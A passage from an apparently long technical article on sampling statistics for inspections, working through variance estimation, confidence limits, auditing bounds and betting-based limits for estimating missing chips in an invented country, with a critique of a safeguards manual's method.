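The factor h is the Horvitz-Thompson weight minus one. It extrapolates only to unchecked items, on the assumption that the facility corrects the mistakes already found. If the facility doesn't correct them, the manual uses the full weight, N/n. Similarly, if the operators in the invented country returned all ten chips that inspectors had found missing, the estimated number missing from the rest of the list would be 2,390.

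The manual's example is a factory that makes low-enriched uranium fuel. Inspectors found 16 mistakes in four of its seven strata:

| Stratum | Items | Checked | Mistakes | Midpoint (kg of uranium) | Effect after scaling and sign (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 470 | 9 | −0.420 | −93 |
| 2 | 47,760 | 470 | 5 | +0.201 | −101 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 15 | 1 | −0.228 | −27 |
| 7 | 800 | 8 | 1 | −0.090 | +9 |

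The total is −212 kilograms, plus or minus 368 at two standard deviations, so the interval runs from −580 to +156. (The manual's printed sum omits the minus signs for strata 2 and 7. Its four terms add up to about −28 as printed and −212 with the signs restored.) According to the manual, there is no reason to believe that the mistakes had a net effect, since the interval includes zero, though a negative value would favor a diverter.

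The result depends heavily on the method's assumption that mistakes are unintentional and that their sizes are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range around the midpoint. In stratum 1, two large differences of −1.503 and +0.663 set the midpoint at −0.420, while the average of the nine differences is only −0.18. Using the actual differences, as Horvitz-Thompson would, changes the total from −212 to about −130 kilograms. Assuming that mistakes are unintentional also conflicts with the method's stated purpose, which is to counter diverters who make "mistakes" to conceal what they have taken. Someone falsifying records would choose the sizes deliberately and has no reason to spread them evenly.

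The margin of 368 kilograms covers only the variation in the size of mistakes. The formula treats the number of mistakes as known, so 1 mistake in a sample of 15 becomes exactly 120 among 1,800 items. That one mistake, of 0.228 kilograms, accounts for 72 percent of the calculated variance, because a rule sets the range for a single mistake at ten times its size in each direction. Strata with no mistakes in the sample add nothing to the variance, even though inspectors checked only 3 items in one of them.

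Method 5.3 would fail for chips. Every missing chip counts as exactly one, so when a stratum has two or more discrepancies, the smallest and largest differences are equal and the calculated margin is zero. All of the sampling uncertainty for chips comes from how many missing ones the sample happens to include, which Method 5.3 leaves out.

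## How far the estimate can be off because of sampling

The inspectors in the invented country estimated 2,400 missing chips, but a different draw of sites and chips would have given a different figure. The variance measures this spread. For an unbiased estimator, it is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true total over all the samples the plan could produce. Its square root, the standard error, is easier to interpret because it is in chips. Here it is about 1,340, more than half the estimate.

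### Errors from the draw of sites and the draw of chips

Suppose the inspectors had checked every chip at the 24 sites they visited. They would know the true number of missing chips at each one, tⱼ, and their national estimate would be

T* = Σ tⱼ/πⱼ, summing over the visited sites

T* can differ from the true total T only because of which sites came up in the draw. The actual estimate T̂ differs from T* only because of which chips came up at those sites. The whole error is the sum of the two:

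T̂ − T = (T* − T) + (T̂ − T*)

For any sample of sites, the second error averages zero over the possible draws of chips. The two errors are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add.

For the chip part of the variance, let Vⱼ be the variance of the site estimate t̂ⱼ over the possible draws of chips at site j. If inspectors visit site j, it adds Vⱼ/πⱼ² to the variance. They visit it with probability πⱼ, so on average it adds Vⱼ/πⱼ.

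The site part depends on which sites tend to come up together. The joint inclusion probability πⱼₖ is the chance that the draw includes both site j and site k. With it, the full formula is

Var(T̂) = Σⱼ Σₖ (πⱼₖ − πⱼπₖ) × (tⱼ/πⱼ) × (tₖ/πₖ) + Σⱼ Vⱼ/πⱼ

Both sums run over all the listed sites, visited or not, and πⱼⱼ means πⱼ.

In 1953 Sen, and independently Yates and Grundy, found another way to write the site part for designs that always visit the same number of sites:

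Σ (πⱼπₖ − πⱼₖ) × (tⱼ/πⱼ − tₖ/πₖ)², summing over all pairs of sites

This Sen-Yates-Grundy form shows that the site part is zero if tⱼ/πⱼ is the same at every site. To estimate the site part from a sample, inspectors sum over the pairs of sites they visited, replace tⱼ with t̂ⱼ, and divide each term by πⱼₖ.

In the invented country, the inspectors draw each stratum separately, so for two sites in different strata πⱼₖ equals πⱼπₖ and the term is zero. The term is also zero for any pair that includes a campus, because inspectors are certain to visit it. For two mid-sized sites, the joint probability is (10/40) × (9/39), or 0.0577, slightly less than the 0.0625 that independent draws would give. Dividing the difference by the joint probability gives 1/12. The ten visited sites have weighted totals of 1,200, 200 and eight zeros, and the squared differences over all 45 pairs add up to 12,840,000,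 so the terms for these pairs add up to a twelfth of that, or 1,070,000.

### The standard error of 1,340

With equal-probability draws at both stages, inspectors don't need to go through the pairs. For a stratum in which they visit a of A sites and check b of B chips at each, the estimated variance is

v = A² × (1 − a/A) × s²/a + (A/a) × Σ B² × (1 − b/B) × sⱼ²/b

Here s² is the sample variance of the a estimated site totals, and sⱼ² is the sample variance of the zeros and ones at site j. With d discrepancies among b chips, sⱼ² = d(b − d)/(b(b − 1)).

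- At the campuses, a equals A, so the first term is zero. One discrepancy among 500 chips gives sⱼ² = 0.002, and the second term is 100,000² × 0.995 × 0.002/500 = 39,800.
- The mid-sized sites have estimated totals of 300, 50 and eight zeros, so s² is about 8,917. The first term is 40² × 0.75 × 8,917/10, or about 1,070,000, as before. The second is 4 × (14,331 + 2,450), or about 67,100.
- The small sites have estimated totals of 40 and nine zeros, so s² is 160. The first term is 200² × 0.95 × 160/10 = 608,000, and the second is 20 × 744.5, or about 14,900.

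| | Campuses | Mid-sized sites | Small sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 0 | 1,070,000 | 608,000 | 1,678,000 |
| Second term | 39,800 | 67,100 | 14,900 | 121,800 |
| Estimated variance | 39,800 | 1,137,100 | 622,900 | 1,799,800 |
| Standard error (chips) | 200 | 1,066 | 789 | 1,342 |

The first term makes up 93 percent of the total, but the choice of sites accounts for less of the uncertainty than that. The first term uses estimated site totals, which vary partly because inspectors checked only some of the chips. Chauvet and Vallée (2018), in *Inference for two-stage sampling designs with application to a panel*, show that the first term includes all of the uncertainty from choosing sites and most of the uncertainty from checking only some of the chips.

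Subtracting the average estimated chip variance per visited site from s² isolates the part due to the choice of sites. This lowers s² from 8,917 to 7,239 for the mid-sized sites and from 160 to 86 for the small ones. The choice of sites accounts for about 1,194,000 of the variance, or 66 percent, and the choice of chips for the other 606,000. This split is rough because only three sites outside the campuses had any discrepancies.

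Even so, checking more chips at the same sites would help less than visiting more sites. If the inspectors checked every chip at all 24 sites, they would check 510,000 chips instead of 4,500, and the standard error would fall only from about 1,340 to 1,090. If they instead made 20 more visits, for a total of 20 mid-sized and 20 small sites, and checked half as many chips at each, they would still check 4,500 chips, and the standard error would be about 1,030. In Chauvet and Vallée's theory, the estimate approaches the true total as the number of visited sites grows, but it may not if only the number of units checked at each site grows.

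A direct draw of 4,500 chips from the national list would have a standard error of about 730 chips if 0.24 percent of chips were missing. The two-stage plan has 3.4 times the variance of that draw. Statisticians call this ratio the design effect. *Multistage sampling* explains that it grows as units within a cluster become more alike.

### When joint probabilities are unknown or awkward

In a real country, inspectors would probably give larger sites a larger chance of a visit. The joint probability of visiting both sites in a pair is then hard to work out, and 244 sites form 29,646 pairs. Statisticians have several methods that avoid this calculation, each with different errors.

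One is to approximate. Brewer and Donadio (2003), in *The High Entropy Variance of the Horvitz-Thompson Estimator*, consider designs with high entropy, meaning that the selected units show no detectable pattern or order. In such designs πⱼₖ is close to πⱼπₖ, and the variance depends almost entirely on the individual inclusion probabilities. The simplest version of their estimator for n visited sites replaces the first term with

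(n/(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − πⱼ) × (t̂ⱼ/πⱼ − T̂/n)²

For the ten mid-sized sites, the approximation again gives 1,070,000, because it is exact for equal-probability draws. When the probabilities are unequal, it is close but not exact. Brewer and Donadio drew 50,000 samples each from 220 city blocks and 281 Swedish municipalities, and the approximate estimators were biased by less than 6 percent. In a smaller exercise with samples of two units, the bias reached about 7 percent.

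A bigger problem is that any variance estimate from a few sites is unstable. In the same simulations, estimates from samples of ten were typically off by 55 to 60 percent of the true variance, and estimates from samples of 40 by 25 to 30 percent. Knowing the exact joint probabilities didn't solve this. Henderson (2006), in *Estimating the Variance of the Horvitz-Thompson Estimator*, compared the exact Sen-Yates-Grundy estimator with nine approximations and found that the exact estimator avoided serious errors more consistently but had a higher mean squared error. The simulated quantities were ones that most units have some of, such as rented dwellings and tax revenue. Most sites have no missing chips, so variance estimates for missing chips are likely to be even less stable.

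The approximation fails for designs that spread the sample out, such as the local pivotal methods, which make neighboring units unlikely to appear together. *Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods* (2026) discusses a remedy from Fattorini (2006), which is to simulate the draw many times and count how often each pair is selected. An inspectorate could do this before the first visit, because the simulation needs only the site list and the selection program. Rare pairs need many runs, because dividing by a poorly estimated small probability makes the variance estimate erratic.

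Another shortcut is to assume that the inspectors drew sites with replacement. This removes the factor (1 − πⱼ) from the formula above. The formula also needs no chip term, because the spread between site estimates already includes the chip error. This shortcut overstates the variance when inspectors visit a sizable share of the sites, because they never actually visit the same site twice.

The jackknife leaves out one visited site at a time, recomputes the estimate from the others and measures how much the estimate changes. For a plain total under the invented country's plan, it gives exactly the with-replacement figure. The bootstrap, as *Other Topics in Survey Sampling* describes it, draws a new set of sites with replacement from the visited ones in each stratum, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. *Coupling methods for multistage sampling* (2015) justifies the bootstrap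 when the share of sites visited tends to zero. With ten visited sites in a stratum, the bootstrap figure is 10 percent lower than the with-replacement one, which partly offsets the overstatement.

For the mid-sized sites, a quarter of which the inspectors visit, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated variance | Compared with the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 1,137,100 | |
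| First term only | 1,070,000 | 6% lower |
| With replacement, or jackknife | 1,426,700 | 25% higher |
| Bootstrap, ten sites redrawn each time | 1,284,000 | 13% higher |

"First term only" means ignoring the second stage, which is a common practice. According to *Multistage sampling*, this leaves out the sum of the within-site variances Vⱼ over all the listed sites. The omission is small if inspectors visit few of the sites. When Chauvet and Vallée simulated samples of 20 to 200 clusters out of 2,000, the omission lowered the variance by no more than 7 percent. But at the four campuses, where the inspectors visit every site, the first term is zero, so the whole variance of 39,800 is left out.

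Escobar and Berger (2013), in *A Jackknife Variance Estimator for Self-Weighted Two-Stage Samples*, tested variance estimates on a labor-force population grouped into 345 clusters. When they sampled 46 percent of the clusters, the ordinary jackknife overstated the variance by 45 to 83 percent. A common correction, which multiplies the result by the share of clusters not sampled, understated the variance by up to 22 percent. That error was largest when they sampled only two people per cluster. Their own jackknife also leaves out individual observations within clusters, and its bias stayed within 5 percent. It does not suit ordered systematic selection, or designs with many strata and very few sites in each.

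Overstating the variance is usually the safer mistake in an inspection, because it leads the inspectors to claim less than they could. Inspectors in the invented country don't need a shortcut, because the exact joint probabilities are simple.

### Designs with no unbiased variance estimator

Under some designs, certain pairs of sites can never be in the same sample. If inspectors visit one site per stratum, no two sites in a stratum can both be selected. Systematic selection has a similar problem. If inspectors pick a random start among the first four mid-sized sites on the list and then take every fourth site, only four samples are possible, and neighbors on the list are never in the same one.

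Suppose a stratum has two sites and the inspectors visit one, chosen by a coin toss. They count every chip there, find 200 missing and estimate that 400 are missing from the stratum. If the other site is also missing 200, they would have estimated 400 whichever site they visited, so the variance of the estimate is zero. If the other site is missing none, they would have estimated zero had they visited it instead, and the variance is 40,000. The inspectors cannot tell which case they are in from the visited site alone.

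The two usual variance estimators are wrong in opposite directions here. The Sen-Yates-Grundy estimator gives zero because it has no pair to sum over. Brewer and Donadio note that it is biased downward whenever some joint probabilities are zero. Horvitz and Thompson's estimator, which divides each term of the first formula by πⱼₖ, gives 80,000. Aronow and Samii, in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, prove that its average exceeds the true variance by twice the sum of the products tⱼtₖ over the pairs that can never appear together. A site can't have a negative number of missing chips, so for chips this error can only make the average too large. For quantities that can be negative, such as the weight differences in the IAEA's method, *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) replaces the unobservable products with an upper bound, which also gives a cautious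 estimate.

The problem is easier to avoid when planning the visits. Inspectors can draw at least two sites from every stratum that they don't visit completely, and they can shuffle the list before a systematic selection. They also need to check at least two chips per site, because a single chip gives no information about variation within the site. *Inference for two-stage sampling in spatial surveys* (Chauvet, Bouriaud and Duong, 2026) likewise requires at least two sampled points per map cell and leaves the one-point case for future work.

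### A standard error of zero

Every estimator described so far fails when the inspectors find no missing chips. All the site estimates are then zero, with no variation between or within sites, so the estimated number of missing chips is zero and so is its standard error. The jackknife and the bootstrap also give a standard error of zero, because they reuse data from the same sample.

The true variance can meanwhile be large. In the earlier case of a single small site missing all 1,000 of its chips, where the estimate is either zero or 20,000, the true standard error is about 4,360. But the inspectors calculate a standard error of zero in 95 percent of draws and about 19,500 in the rest. The variance estimator is still unbiased, because 5 percent of 19,500² is about 4,360², but no single inspection produces an estimate close to the true variance.

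A sample with a few discrepancies can mislead in the same way. Suppose that four of the 40 mid-sized sites are each missing 300 chips. Inspectors who visit ten of the 40 at random have a 30 percent chance of missing all four. When that happens, the mid-sized stratum adds nothing to the estimate or its standard error, although the true standard error for that stratum is about 1,110. If the only discrepancy they find is one missing chip at a campus, they will report 200 missing chips with a standard error of 200, when at least 1,200 are missing.

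When the estimate is too low, its standard error tends to be too low as well. In the invented country, if the inspectors had drawn a complete site instead of mid-sized site A, they would have estimated 1,200 missing chips instead of 2,400, with a standard error of about 840 instead of 1,340.

Auditors faced this problem decades ago because most of the entries they check are correct. National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes a study of 55 sets of customer accounts chosen because they contained many errors. Even in these accounts, the median error rate was 2.4 percent, ten times the estimated share of missing chips in the invented country. According to the report, intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable for such data, and the estimated standard deviation is zero when the sample contains no errors.

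Some fixes keep the usual formulas and replace the zero. *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits* (2018) puts a confidence bound on the error rate into the variance formula in place of the observed rate. Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, add "phantom data" from an imagined earlier survey. They needed such a fix for a 2018 health survey of Zambia that estimated the share of children too thin for their height, because the variance of the estimate could not be calculated in 24 of 115 districts. In an inspection, though, someone would have to choose the share of missing chips in the phantom data. The result would then depend on that choice as well as on the sample, and an operator could reasonably dispute it.

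*SignalCount* (2026), which describes software for estimating how many records in a database match a query, warns that an interval of zero to zero "would claim a certainty the sample cannot support." The software instead reports an upper limit based on the chance of drawing a sample with no matches. In 1963, Kenneth Stringer, an auditor at Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, presented a method that did not rely on the normal distribution and also gave a usable limit when every sampled item was correct.

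## Confidence limits when few missing chips are found

The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the invented country, the interval is 2,400 ± 1.96 × 1,342, or about −230 to 5,030 missing chips. The lower end is wrong because the inspectors already know of ten missing chips. They could raise it to 10, but the upper end comes from the same calculation and is no more reliable.

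Statisticians judge methods for computing confidence intervals by their coverage, the share of possible samples in which the interval contains the true number of missing chips. A 95 percent interval should have 95 percent coverage, but the usual interval can have far less when inspectors find few missing chips.

### Why the usual interval fails

The figure of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which is symmetric. An estimate follows that distribution closely if it is the sum of many independent contributions of similar size. Here the whole estimate comes from four sites, and half of it comes from mid-sized site A. The possible estimates are skewed, since many samples would give an estimate somewhat too low and a few would give one much too high.

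The standard error also rises and falls with the estimate. The table extends the earlier comparison of draws with and without mid-sized site A by adding a draw with two such sites.

| Mid-sized sites like A in the draw | Estimate | Standard error | Usual 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 838 | −440 to 2,840 |
| One | 2,400 | 1,342 | −230 to 5,030 |
| Two | 3,600 | 1,630 | 410 to 6,790 |

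If 3,000 chips were missing, the first interval would exclude that number and the other two would contain it. Low estimates come with short intervals, so most intervals that exclude the true number lie below it, which is the worse error for an inspectorate.

A better standard error would not fix the usual interval. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, found that it performed poorly in simulations even when calculated with the true variance, and they recommend dropping it altogether.

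Inspectors often want a single upper limit instead of an interval. A one-sided 95 percent upper limit should fall below the true number in at most 5 percent of draws, and a one-sided lower limit should fall above it in at most 5 percent. The normal method uses 1.645 standard errors, which gives a lower limit of about 190 and an upper limit of about 4,600. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) explains that skewness reduces the accuracy of one-sided limits more than that of two-sided intervals. In a two-sided interval, too many failures at one end can partly offset too few at the other.

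### Effective sample size and exact binomial limits

If the inspectors had drawn chips independently from the whole list, they could have used exact binomial limits, which don't assume a bell curve. The upper limit is the share of missing chips at which a sample would contain as few discrepancies as the inspectors found, or fewer, only 5 percent of the time. The lower limit is the share at which it would contain as many or more only 5 percent of the time. Ten discrepancies in 4,500 independent checks would give limits of about 1,200 and 3,800 missing chips.

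The 4,500 checks were not independent, because they came from only 24 sites. Korn and Graubard proposed a simple repair in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998). They keep the binomial formula but put in the effective sample size, which is the number of independent checks that would give an equally precise estimate. The calculation has four steps:

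1. Express the estimate and its variance as shares of the list. The estimated share is p = 2,400/1,000,000 = 0.0024, and its variance is v = 1,799,800/1,000,000² = 0.0000018.
2. Divide p(1 − p) by v to get the effective sample size, which is about 1,330. This equals the 4,500 checks divided by the design effect of 3.4.
3. Multiply the effective sample size by p to get the effective number of discrepancies, 1,330 × 0.0024 = 3.2.
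4. Work out the binomial limits for 3.2 discrepancies in 1,330 checks.

The binomial limits have an equivalent form that accepts fractional numbers of discrepancies. With x discrepancies in n checks, the one-sided lower limit is the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, and the one-sided upper limit is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. For the 3.2 discrepancies here, the limits are 0.069 and 0.60 percent of the list, or about 690 and 6,000 chips.

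The estimated variance is itself uncertain, so Korn and Graubard also multiply the effective sample size by the square of a ratio of two Student's t percentiles. The first has n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the second has as many as the number of visited sites minus the number of strata. Excluding the campuses, which are not chosen by a draw, the inspectors have 20 sites in two strata, which gives 18 degrees of freedom. The resulting factor of 0.90 reduces the effective sample size to about 1,200, and the limits become 630 and 6,300.

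The method works unchanged for two-stage draws because the variance in step 2 already includes both stages. It also shows why extra checks at the same site add so little information. If chips at the same site have correlation ρ and inspectors check b chips at each site, the design effect is roughly 1 + (b − 1)ρ, a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. With 200 checks per site, a correlation of just 0.01 gives a design effect of about 3. The 2,000 checks at mid-sized sites would then provide about as much information as 670 independent ones.

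### Coverage in simulations

The method did well in the conditions it was designed for. Gray, Haslett and Kuzmicich report in *Confidence Intervals for Proportions Estimated from Complex Sample Designs* that Korn and Graubard simulated typical US household surveys, which have few clusters and many sampled units in each. The largest weight in the simulations was at most about ten times the smallest. The method's coverage was closer to the stated level than that of the normal interval, a Poisson interval, or an interval based on a logit transformation. The chip inspection has a similar structure, and its weights differ only by a factor of two.

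Gray and his colleagues studied a harder case, a 1999 survey of gambling in New Zealand that reached 6,452 people. They estimated that 1.3 percent of adults were problem gamblers and 0.5 percent were pathological gamblers. The survey took one person per household, and its weights varied by a factor of 40, so they doubted that the earlier simulations applied. They also thought they knew too little about such a rare group to simulate it convincingly, so they developed a new form of bootstrap. An inspectorate would have the same difficulty, because a simulation needs assumptions about where the missing chips are.

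*Confidence intervals for weighted proportions* compares several methods and applies them to a stratified two-stage survey of depression in adolescents. Computing exact binomial limits within each stratum and combining them with a rescaling factor gave the best coverage. Methods based on the binomial variance tended to err downward, while the exact limits tended to err upward.

Franco and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 648 combinations of sample size, cluster size, true share and other settings, and 10,000 samples for each. They drew whole clusters of up to seven units from populations of 10,000. When they used the true effective sample size, the alternatives to the normal interval generally had good coverage. When they estimated it from the sample, all the intervals had too little coverage under clustering, especially if the expected number of effective discrepancies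 was small. That number is about 3.2 for the invented country, near the low end of their range.

Franco and colleagues preferred two less cautious alternatives to the exact limits, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Wilson's method starts from the same normal approximation but calculates the variance from each candidate share instead of the observed one. With an effective sample size of 1,330, its one-sided limits are about 990 and 5,800 chips. The exact limits tended to be wider and to contain the true value more often than necessary. That extra caution is useful for an upper limit on missing chips, and Franco and colleagues reserve the exact limits for cases where caution matters most.

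These results may be too optimistic for chips. The smallest true share in the simulations was 5 percent, about 20 times the estimated share of missing chips in the example. Franco and colleagues also excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, which is the estimate inspectors get when they find no missing chips. R Documentation's *svyciprop*, which describes a widely used routine for such intervals, warns that all the routine's methods have too little coverage for shares close enough to zero. None of them works if the observed share is exactly zero.

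The method can give an upper limit that is far too low. For example, if four of the 40 mid-sized sites are each missing 600 chips and another 400 are missing across the campuses, the true total is 2,800. In 30 percent of draws, the inspectors visit none of the four sites. They would then typically find two missing chips, both at campuses, and estimate a total of 400. If those two chips are at different campuses, the estimated variance is so small that the effective sample size is about 5,000, more than the number of chips the inspectors checked. The upper limit is then about 1,260, less than half the true total, and the normal upper limit is about 860. In this example, both methods have a coverage of about 70 percent instead of the nominal 95 percent.

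The true effective sample size in this case is about 620. If the inspectors knew this, the same estimate of 400 would give an upper limit of about 5,600, which is high enough to include the true number. This fits Franco and colleagues' explanation that most of the lost coverage comes from uncertainty about the effective sample size.

To address this, they estimate the variance with a model that assumes every cluster in a stratum has the same expected share of positive cases, and that units in the same cluster are equally correlated throughout the population. This pools information across clusters and makes the effective sample size more stable. In their simulations, it improved coverage and widened intervals by about 7 percent on average. But it would help little in the case above, where the visited mid-sized sites have no discrepancies to pool. It also gives up the design-based approach,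 because it relies on assumptions about how missing chips cluster. Those assumptions would not hold if an operator emptied a few sites and left the rest alone.

### Limits from auditing

Auditors often sample dollars instead of invoices. They pick a dollar at random from the company's recorded total, find the invoice it belongs to, and check that invoice. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be checked as one for $1,000. If the true amount of the $10,000 invoice is $9,600, each of its recorded dollars has an error of 4 percent, which auditors call its tainting. Most taintings are zero, a few are small, and occasionally one is 100 percent.

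The size-proportional draw used with the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator does the same for chips. The site corresponds to the invoice, and the share of its chips that are missing corresponds to the tainting. In the earlier example, 600,000 chips are listed outside the campuses. Inspectors made 20 visits there and found 4, 3 and 0.5 percent of chips missing on three of them and none missing on the other 17.

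The bound that Stringer presented in 1963, after developing it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton, starts from the exact binomial upper limits. Let u₀ be the upper limit on the error rate when n draws contain no errors, u₁ the limit when they contain one, and so on. Sort the taintings from largest to smallest, z₁, z₂, …, z_m. The bound on the overall share is

u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)z₁ + (u₂ − u₁)z₂ + … + (u_m − u_{m−1})z_m

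For 20 draws at 95 percent confidence, u₀ is 13.9 percent, and the next three limits are 21.6, 28.3 and 34.4 percent. The bound is therefore

13.91 + 7.70 × 0.04 + 6.65 × 0.03 + 6.11 × 0.005 = 14.45 percent

which is about 87,000 of the 600,000 chips. Nearly all of it comes from u₀. That term treats any error the draws have missed as total, as if an unvisited site with missing chips might be missing all of them. Even if all 20 sites had been complete, the bound would have been 83,000.

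Stringer's bound is generally too cautious, with coverage above the stated level. In simulations with samples of 120, an alternative that combined a distribution-free inequality with a bootstrap was 13 percent smaller on average and still reliable for a wide range of populations. Pap and van Zuijlen (2000) analyze several modifications of Stringer's formula meant to make the bound less cautious. Some of these assume a conjecture that the coefficients u₁ − u₀, u₂ − u₁ and so on keep decreasing at ordinary confidence levels. In this example they do decrease, from 7.70 to 6.65 to 6.11.

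The multinomial bound uses more of the information in the taintings. Auditors sort them into classes, such as whole percentages from 0 to 100, and consider every division of the recorded dollars among those classes. They discard any division that would give a result at least as favorable as the observed one less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is the largest total error among the remaining divisions. It is usually tighter than Stringer's, but the gain would be small here. If 13.9 percent of a country's chips were at completely emptied sites, inspectors would still have a 5 percent chance of making 20 clean visits, so the multinomial bound cannot go below 83,000 either. No auditing bound has been best for every population in the comparisons made so far.

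If inspectors draw single chips and check nothing else at the site, each tainting is either 0 or 1. Both auditing bounds then reduce to the exact binomial limit, which is about 3,800 for ten missing chips in 4,500 independent draws. The limit rises to 87,000 when there are only 20 independent draws. Both bounds can be used with two-stage samples in which inspectors estimate each site's missing share from some of its chips, provided they draw the sites independently and in proportion to size. Neither bound fits the invented country's plan, which draws sites without replacement and separately by stratum.

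Election auditors have a closely related problem. They draw batches of ballots, count each batch by hand, and compare the count with the reported result. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that errors in elections and accounts are usually zero or small but can be large, which can make approximations based on standard distributions very inaccurate. Some of these audits draw batches in proportion to the largest error each could contain and use a trinomial bound, which is closely related to the multinomial bound. A batch is like a site where inspectors count every chip, so the sample has only one stage.

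### Limits that hold for any number of visits

The share of chips missing at a site must be between 0 and 1, and that alone is enough to set an upper limit with guaranteed coverage, however few sites the inspectors visit. The best-known limit of this kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality (1963), which gives a one-sided 95 percent margin of √(ln 20 / (2n)) for the average of n independent draws.

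*CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI benchmarks, uses a stratified form of the inequality. Its quantities run from −1 to 1, so for shares between 0 and 1 the margin is half as large. With one-sided limits it becomes

√( (ln 20 / 2) × Σ W²/n )

where W is each stratum's share of the list and n is its number of independent draws. The mid-sized sites have W = 0.4 and n = 10, and the small sites have W = 0.2 and n = 10. Each campus is a stratum of its own with W = 0.1 and n = 500, because the inspectors draw chips there directly. The margin is 17.3 percent of the list, so the upper limit is about 176,000 missing chips. It remains valid when inspectors check only some of the chips at each site. *CleanScore* itself warns that such limits can be "too wide to be useful" and always reports the normal interval beside them.

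Other inequalities use the variance to get narrower limits, but they need more data. Shekhar and Ramdas (2026), in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*, give one such inequality, due to Bardenet and Maillard. It requires the true variance, which inspectors don't know. A version that uses the observed variance has additional terms. Even the first version includes a term that does not depend on the variance and shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of draws. For 10 sites out of 40 at two-sided 95 percent confidence, that term alone is slightly more than 1, so the interval would allow every chip at every mid-sized site to be missing. *Randomization Inference with Concentration Inequalities* (2026) extends limits of both types to clustered and stratified experiments, in which researchers assign treatments at random instead of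 choosing sites.

### Betting against a claimed total

Betting methods usually give tighter limits with the same guarantee. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas set out the general approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). To test whether a given number of chips could be missing, a statistician imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that fewer are missing, at odds that would be fair if the number were correct. If the number is correct or too low, the gambler cannot expect to make money and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So if the gambler does reach $20, the statistician rules the number out at 95 percent confidence.

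Take the 20 size-proportional visits again and test the claim that 100,000 of the 600,000 chips are missing, a share of m = 1/6. The boldest permitted bet multiplies the money by (1 − X)/(1 − m) after a visit that finds a share X missing. Each clean visit therefore multiplies it by 1.2. The visit that found 4 percent missing multiplies it by 1.2 × 0.96, and the other two work in the same way. After 20 visits the gambler has

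1.2²⁰ × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.995 = $35.50

which rules out 100,000. Repeating the test for other numbers gives an upper limit of about 85,000, slightly below Stringer's 87,000.

The confidence limit can be calculated without a full count at each site. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, assume only that each observation is between 0 and 1 and that its expected value, given all earlier observations, is the quantity being estimated. Suppose that inspectors pick sites with replacement, in proportion to size, and check a fresh random sample of chips at each visit. The share missing in each sample then meets both conditions, so the limit is valid for a two-stage draw.

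The betting method also works for the country's actual plan, in which inspectors never visit a site twice. Hoeffding's comparison of draws with and without replacement, in the same 1963 paper, implies that limits designed for independent visits stay valid under this plan. The method runs the bets separately for the mid-sized and small sites and multiplies the two results. The largest total not ruled out is about 106,000 missing chips outside the campuses. In that worst case, all of them are at mid-sized sites, where only ten visits represent 400,000 chips.

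If the gambler makes the boldest bet and a single visit finds a completely empty site, the gambler loses everything and can never rule out any number of missing chips. Practical methods stake less and adjust each bet using earlier results. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas choose the bets so that, with many independent draws, the interval becomes as narrow as the normal interval. In their simulations, a version with some added randomness gave the narrowest intervals to date, and they also have a variant for draws without replacement. But that advantage appears in large samples, and 20 visits is far short of that. If inspectors draw chips directly in a single stage, exact limits are available and betting adds little.

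### Audits that can stop early

Unlike the other limits, betting limits stay valid throughout the inspection, so inspectors can check the limit after each visit and stop once it is low enough. If they did this with Korn and Graubard's limits, they would tend to stop after a lucky run of clean sites, and coverage would fall.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, use this to audit accounts. The auditor draws one transaction at a time, checks it completely, and continues until the interval for the misstated share of the money is narrower than a chosen width. After every draw, the auditor may change each remaining transaction's chance of selection, as long as the new chances are set before the next draw. Inspectors could likewise shift their visits toward suspicious sites partway through without biasing the result, if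 every site kept a known chance of selection above zero.

In simulations, drawing transactions in proportion to recorded value generally required fewer checks than giving each one an equal chance, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. The method also combines the betting interval with a purely logical one, since the total error must be at least what the auditor has found and at most that amount plus the value of everything unchecked. Accurate predictions from an AI system narrow the interval further. If the predictions are unrelated to the errors, the method gradually stops using them.

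This version is for single-stage draws. After each draw, it subtracts the error just found from the claimed total to get the amount that should remain in the unchecked transactions, so the auditor must know the drawn transaction's exact error. Inspectors who check 200 of a site's 10,000 chips can only estimate how many are missing there. They would have to count the whole site or use the more cautious version for independent visits.

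Election audits already use the special case in which every ballot has the same weight. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) applies the idea to elections in which voters rank the candidates. It simulates audits that draw ballots one at a time until the test confirms the announced winner or every ballot has been read, using 1,000 random orders for each contest. An audit only has to confirm a winner, which can take few ballots if the margin is wide. The closest equivalent for chips would be to confirm that fewer than an agreed number are missing.

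### The limits compared

The table gives one-sided 95 percent limits for the invented country. The first two methods rely on the observed spread between sites, while the last four allow for unvisited sites with far larger losses than any the inspectors saw. The next section covers how large those losses could be when a sample has no discrepancies.

| Method | What it assumes | Limits in the example (missing chips) | Main weakness |
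|---|---|---|---|
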